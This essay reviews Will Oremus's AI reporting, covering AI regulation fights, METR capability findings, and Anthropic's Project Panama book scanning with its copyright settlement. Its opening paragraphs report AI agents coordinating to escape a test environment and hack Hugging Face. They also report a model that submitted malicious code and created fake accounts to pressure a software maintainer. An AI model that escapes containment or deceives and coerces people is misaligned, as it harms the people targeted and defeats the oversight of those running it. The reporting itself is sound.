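In 2023 Oremus called the fear of AI going rogue "speculative" and "far-off", but by the summer of 2026 that description no longer fit. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their own advanced models. According to Thompson, OpenAI's agents worked together to escape their test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so investigators could read what they had been planning.

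The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. Its October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer's chatbot would not behave this way. But when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, even though it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful.

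The division between "too smart" and "too dumb" doesn't fit this incident well. The model was skilled enough to plan an attack and deceive a stranger, as people in AI safety had warned. People had also trusted it with more access than it could safely have, which was the concern in AI ethics. Oremus was right to ask what happens when organizations delegate decisions to AI, but he expected the trouble to come from incompetence, and here the model's competence made it worse.

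Evidence about AI's abilities also counts against his view. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. These results make "too dumb" a poor general description of today's AI. They also show that the cost problem Oremus described in June 2023 did not hold the technology back for long, although he had predicted only a short-term effect on quality.

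However, if a model fails at a task half the time, a company that sees only its successes may trust it too much. METR's tasks are also easier to check than medical advice or hiring decisions. Oremus's warning still applies to medicine and hiring, and it may matter more now because people have better reasons to rely on AI than they had in 2023.

### Who is capturing whom?

Oremus's joke about regulatory capture became a serious political argument, mostly among people who wanted less regulation than he seemed to want. In his Paris speech, Vance suggested that AI companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. That October, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, published an essay urging people to admit that AI could threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"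 (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

The two men were still arguing in August 2026, when Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state driver's license offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In November, Amodei set out detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the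 next one. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called this "regulatory capture" too.

The accusation is not absurd, because a large company can afford assessments and auditors more easily than a small rival can, and a rule that slows everyone down may help whoever is ahead. But Amodei was asking for a government that could stop Anthropic's own training, and for inspectors inside its offices. It would be odd for a company to want that unless it expected to control the inspectors. Much would depend on who wrote the tests and who appointed the testers, so Altman's offer to recommend a regulator is more worrying than anything on Amodei's list.

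In 2023, Oremus asked which rules a company was inviting and which it was resisting, and he judged Altman by the rules his company resisted. Those questions are still useful, and applying them to Amodei would mean looking at Anthropic's position on copyright, disclosure of training data and liability. None of these is among the main measures Amodei proposed in November.

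## Reporting on AI companies and AI policy

Oremus's reporting shifted gradually from social media to AI, and Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of will oremus* gives a rough idea of when. The directory lists five interviews with him from 2025, only one of them about AI. The other four covered Meta's fact-checking, President Trump's order on online speech, Elon Musk's feuds with news organizations, and Sammy's Law, a bipartisan bill to help parents monitor their children's social media. The directory lists five more interviews from January to March 2026, four of them about AI.

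### Who gets to regulate AI

In May 2025, Oremus's newsletter covered a budget-bill clause that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. When Congress preempts, or overrides, state laws, it often sets a national standard in their place, but this clause contained none. Republicans had put it in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so Democrats could not have filibustered it. Oremus reported that Democrats and consumer advocates were furious.

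Supporters of the ban did not want AI companies to face fifty different sets of rules. Opponents answered that Congress had passed no general AI law, so a ban on state laws would leave very little in force. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who had asked Sam Altman about Garth Brooks's music in 2023, proposed removing the clause, and on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

That December, Trump tried another approach, an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot void a state law by itself, so those laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, though people who work on AI safety disagreed about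 whether it was good enough.

Three weeks after the Senate vote, Trump signed three other orders on AI, and Oremus explained them on PBS NewsHour that day. One encouraged exports of American AI, and another made it easier to build large data centers. The third, aimed at "ideological bias" in chatbots, set conditions for the AI models that federal agencies buy. It was the closest of the three to online speech, his former beat.

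The July order looks a little like the government pressure on platforms that Trump had condemned in January. The administration can fairly reply that choosing what to buy is different from telling a company what to delete. But a company may not want to build a separate chatbot for the government, so a purchasing rule could also change the answers the public gets.

### Project Panama

On January 27, 2026, the Post published *Court filings reveal Anthropic's secret plan to destructively scan millions of books*, by Aaron Schaffer, Oremus and Nitasha Tiku. The story drew on more than 4,000 pages of documents from a copyright suit that book authors had filed against Anthropic. A judge had unsealed many of the documents the week before.

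AI companies wanted books for the quality of their writing. In a January 2023 document, an Anthropic cofounder suggested that books could teach a model "how to write well", while the web would teach it "low quality internet speak". By then the company had already acquired many books without paying for them. Over 11 days in June 2021, cofounder Ben Mann had personally downloaded fiction and nonfiction from LibGen, a "shadow library" that shares books online without permission. A year later, a website called the Pirate Library Mirror opened and said it deliberately broke copyright law. Mann sent colleagues the link with the message "just in time!!!" Anthropic said in court that it never trained a commercial model on the LibGen files and never used the Mirror's files to train any complete model.

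In early 2024 Anthropic stepped up a different approach, called Project Panama. In an internal plan, staff described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and wrote that they did not want anyone to know about it. The company hired Tom Turvey to run the project. Turvey was a Google executive who had, two decades earlier, helped create Google Books, a legally contested scanning project.

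Anthropic bought its books from used-book dealers, including Better World Books and the British company World of Books, often tens of thousands at a time. A contractor planned to cut off the spines with a hydraulic machine and run the loose pages through high-speed scanners. A recycling company would then collect the paper. This method destroys the books, but it is much faster than turning pages under a camera.

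According to the contractor's proposal, Anthropic wanted to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months, or roughly 2,700 to 11,000 a day. Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on buying and cutting books. Redactions hide the exact cost and the final number of books, so the "millions" in the headline is hard to verify. The Post used the more cautious phrase "potentially millions" in its podcast description.

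Anthropic's staff also considered getting books from libraries and from the Strand, a used bookstore in New York. The Strand told the Post it never sold the company any books. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, highlighted the library passages for a site read by librarians. Anthropic employees had discussed approaching the New York Public Library, or "a new library that is chronically underfunded". The reporters could not determine whether the company followed up on either idea.

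The scanning was already public. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported five months earlier that a judge had ruled for Anthropic over books it had bought and digitized. The Post added the code name, the suppliers, a sense of the cost, and evidence that the company wanted to keep the project quiet. The secrecy may have had an ordinary explanation, though it looks bad, since a buyer who announces that it wants every used book in the world will probably pay more for them.

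### What the judge allowed and what Anthropic paid for

In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, accepted Anthropic's fair use defense for training AI models on books. Fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative" because a model learns from books to produce something different, and he compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

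He also accepted the scanning, which he treated as a change of format. Anthropic had bought each paper copy and replaced it with one digital copy. Destroying the paper copies, which upset many readers, helped the company in court because it kept the number of copies from increasing.

Alsup took a different view of piracy, writing that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", as SiliconANGLE reported. eWeek's *Anthropic Agrees to $1.5B Settlement in Authors’ Copyright Case* describes this as a finding that the downloads were illegal. The Post wrote more cautiously that the company may have infringed the authors' copyright, which fits better with a trial still to come in December.

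| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling, June 2025 | What the settlement pays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models on books | Fair use | Nothing |
| Bought paper books, scanned them and destroyed them | Fair use | Nothing |
| Downloaded pirated copies and kept them | Not fair use; trial to follow | About $3,000 per book |

Before any trial, Alsup let three authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the number of books in the class action at 482,460, far fewer than the seven million pirated copies Anthropic had kept. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, so the company could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, which is about $3,100 a book, or roughly 2 percent of the maximum.

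Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had taken from shadow libraries but did not admit wrongdoing. The authors' lawyers called the deal the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in history, according to infoDOCKET's *Media Roundup* (2025). They asked the court for final approval in a March motion, *Anthropic proposed final settlement* (2026).

A novel's author and publisher can claim about $3,000 if Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy and the novel qualified for the class. They get nothing for a used copy that the company bought, cut from its spine and scanned, because secondhand sales do not pay royalties. For those copies, Anthropic paid used-book dealers and the scanning contractor.

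Anthropic relied on this distinction in its reply to the Post. Aparna Sridhar, its deputy general counsel, said that Alsup's ruling "remains intact" and that the company had settled over how it acquired some of its material. She is right, but her answer leaves out that Anthropic had the pirated books for years before it started buying paper ones in bulk.

### "A smart call"

Schaffer, Oremus and Tiku ended their article with a partial defense of Project Panama. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, told them that scanning physical books instead of downloading shadow libraries had "turned out to be a smart call" and was an example of Anthropic "taking a more restrained approach". Grimmelmann was talking about the law, but buying a book is also ethically better than stealing one, even if the author is not paid in either case.

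Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who runs a nonprofit for creators' rights, told the Post that AI companies owed creators more than they had paid and that the whole industry needed a "reset". He was arguing about what the law should require, which a fair use ruling would not settle. In 2023 Oremus had criticized Altman for passing over AI companies' use of copyrighted work when senators asked about music. The court files showed that use in detail.

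Meta's conduct looks worse than Anthropic's. Authors who sued Meta in a separate case said documents showed that the company had considered paying for books, then downloaded millions from pirate sites. "Torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right," one engineer wrote in 2023. Torrenting software often uploads parts of a file to other people while it downloads, so Meta may also have been distributing pirated books. The engineer later raised this with the company's lawyers.

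According to an internal email from that December, Meta had approved LibGen for training Llama 3 after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. The email's writer worried that press coverage of the pirated data could weaken Meta's position with regulators. The following April, an employee explained that Meta was using rented Amazon servers for the downloads so that nobody could trace them to the company.

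Meta won the part of its case about training. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the authors had not shown that Meta's models could harm sales of their books, but he let them continue with the claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies. Meta denies doing so and declined to comment to the Post. OpenAI admits downloading LibGen but told a court that it deleted the files before releasing ChatGPT. The article disclosed that OpenAI has a content partnership with the Post.

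Grimmelmann thought the companies had "talked themselves into a fallacy". The research behind chatbots began in universities, where people broadly accept training on copyrighted material. Researchers carried on after their models became products, and by the time the problem was obvious, the companies had spent too much and were competing too hard to stop. This is a plausible excuse for the early downloads, but a weaker one for Meta in 2024, when its staff were telling one another that the practice was risky.

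Oremus discussed the investigation on the paper's podcast, Post Reports, two days after it appeared. He then appeared on The Vergecast, in an episode called "Millions of books died so Claude could live", and on the St. Louis radio station KMOX. More than six months later, Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) credited the Post with the first report and called Anthropic's efforts "shadowy". Most headlines were about the cut-up books, although it was the stolen ones that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. The newsletter of the Numismatic Bibliomania Society, a group devoted to writing about coins, ran one of the fairer follow-ups and reprinted Grimmelmann's defense.

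Destroying a rare book does more harm to readers than cutting up one of thousands of copies of an old bestseller. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Dutch dealer in old and rare books named de Vries had received a bulk order by email, with no explanation of what the books were for. He rarely gets orders by email, and those are for one book at most. The message did not mention AI, but Fortune reported it while AI companies were looking beyond the open internet for good writing. Anthropic told Tom's Guide (*Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*) that none of its programs "buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books" and that the whole industry sources books for training.

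Amazon scans and destroys books to train AI. In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, an anonymous employee describes working at one such site, which shares a building with Amazon's print-on-demand business. The Post's January article named Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI as companies that had gone to great lengths to get training data, and mentioned Amazon only as the owner of the servers Meta rented. Jeff Bezos owns the Post, but the simplest explanation for the omission is that the reporters were working from court records in lawsuits against other companies.

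### An AI byline in Cleveland

In March 2026 Oremus talked to Marketplace Tech about the Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper that was using AI to write articles and giving it a byline. He said many publications were experimenting with AI, but the Plain Dealer had gone further than most. Its editor, Chris Quinn, considers AI critical to the paper's success.

Oremus had been relaxed about Quakebot in 2014, but a template cannot generate false information the way a language model can. An AI byline at least shows readers how the article was produced, but it gives them no one to hold responsible, so Quinn and the other editors have to answer for the mistakes.

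Quinn's case is easier to understand after that winter's cuts at the Post. For a paper with too few reporters, the alternative to an article written by AI may be no article. Whether the AI article is better than none depends on how carefully someone checks it, which also takes staff.

Later that month The Atlantic hired Oremus to continue this coverage.
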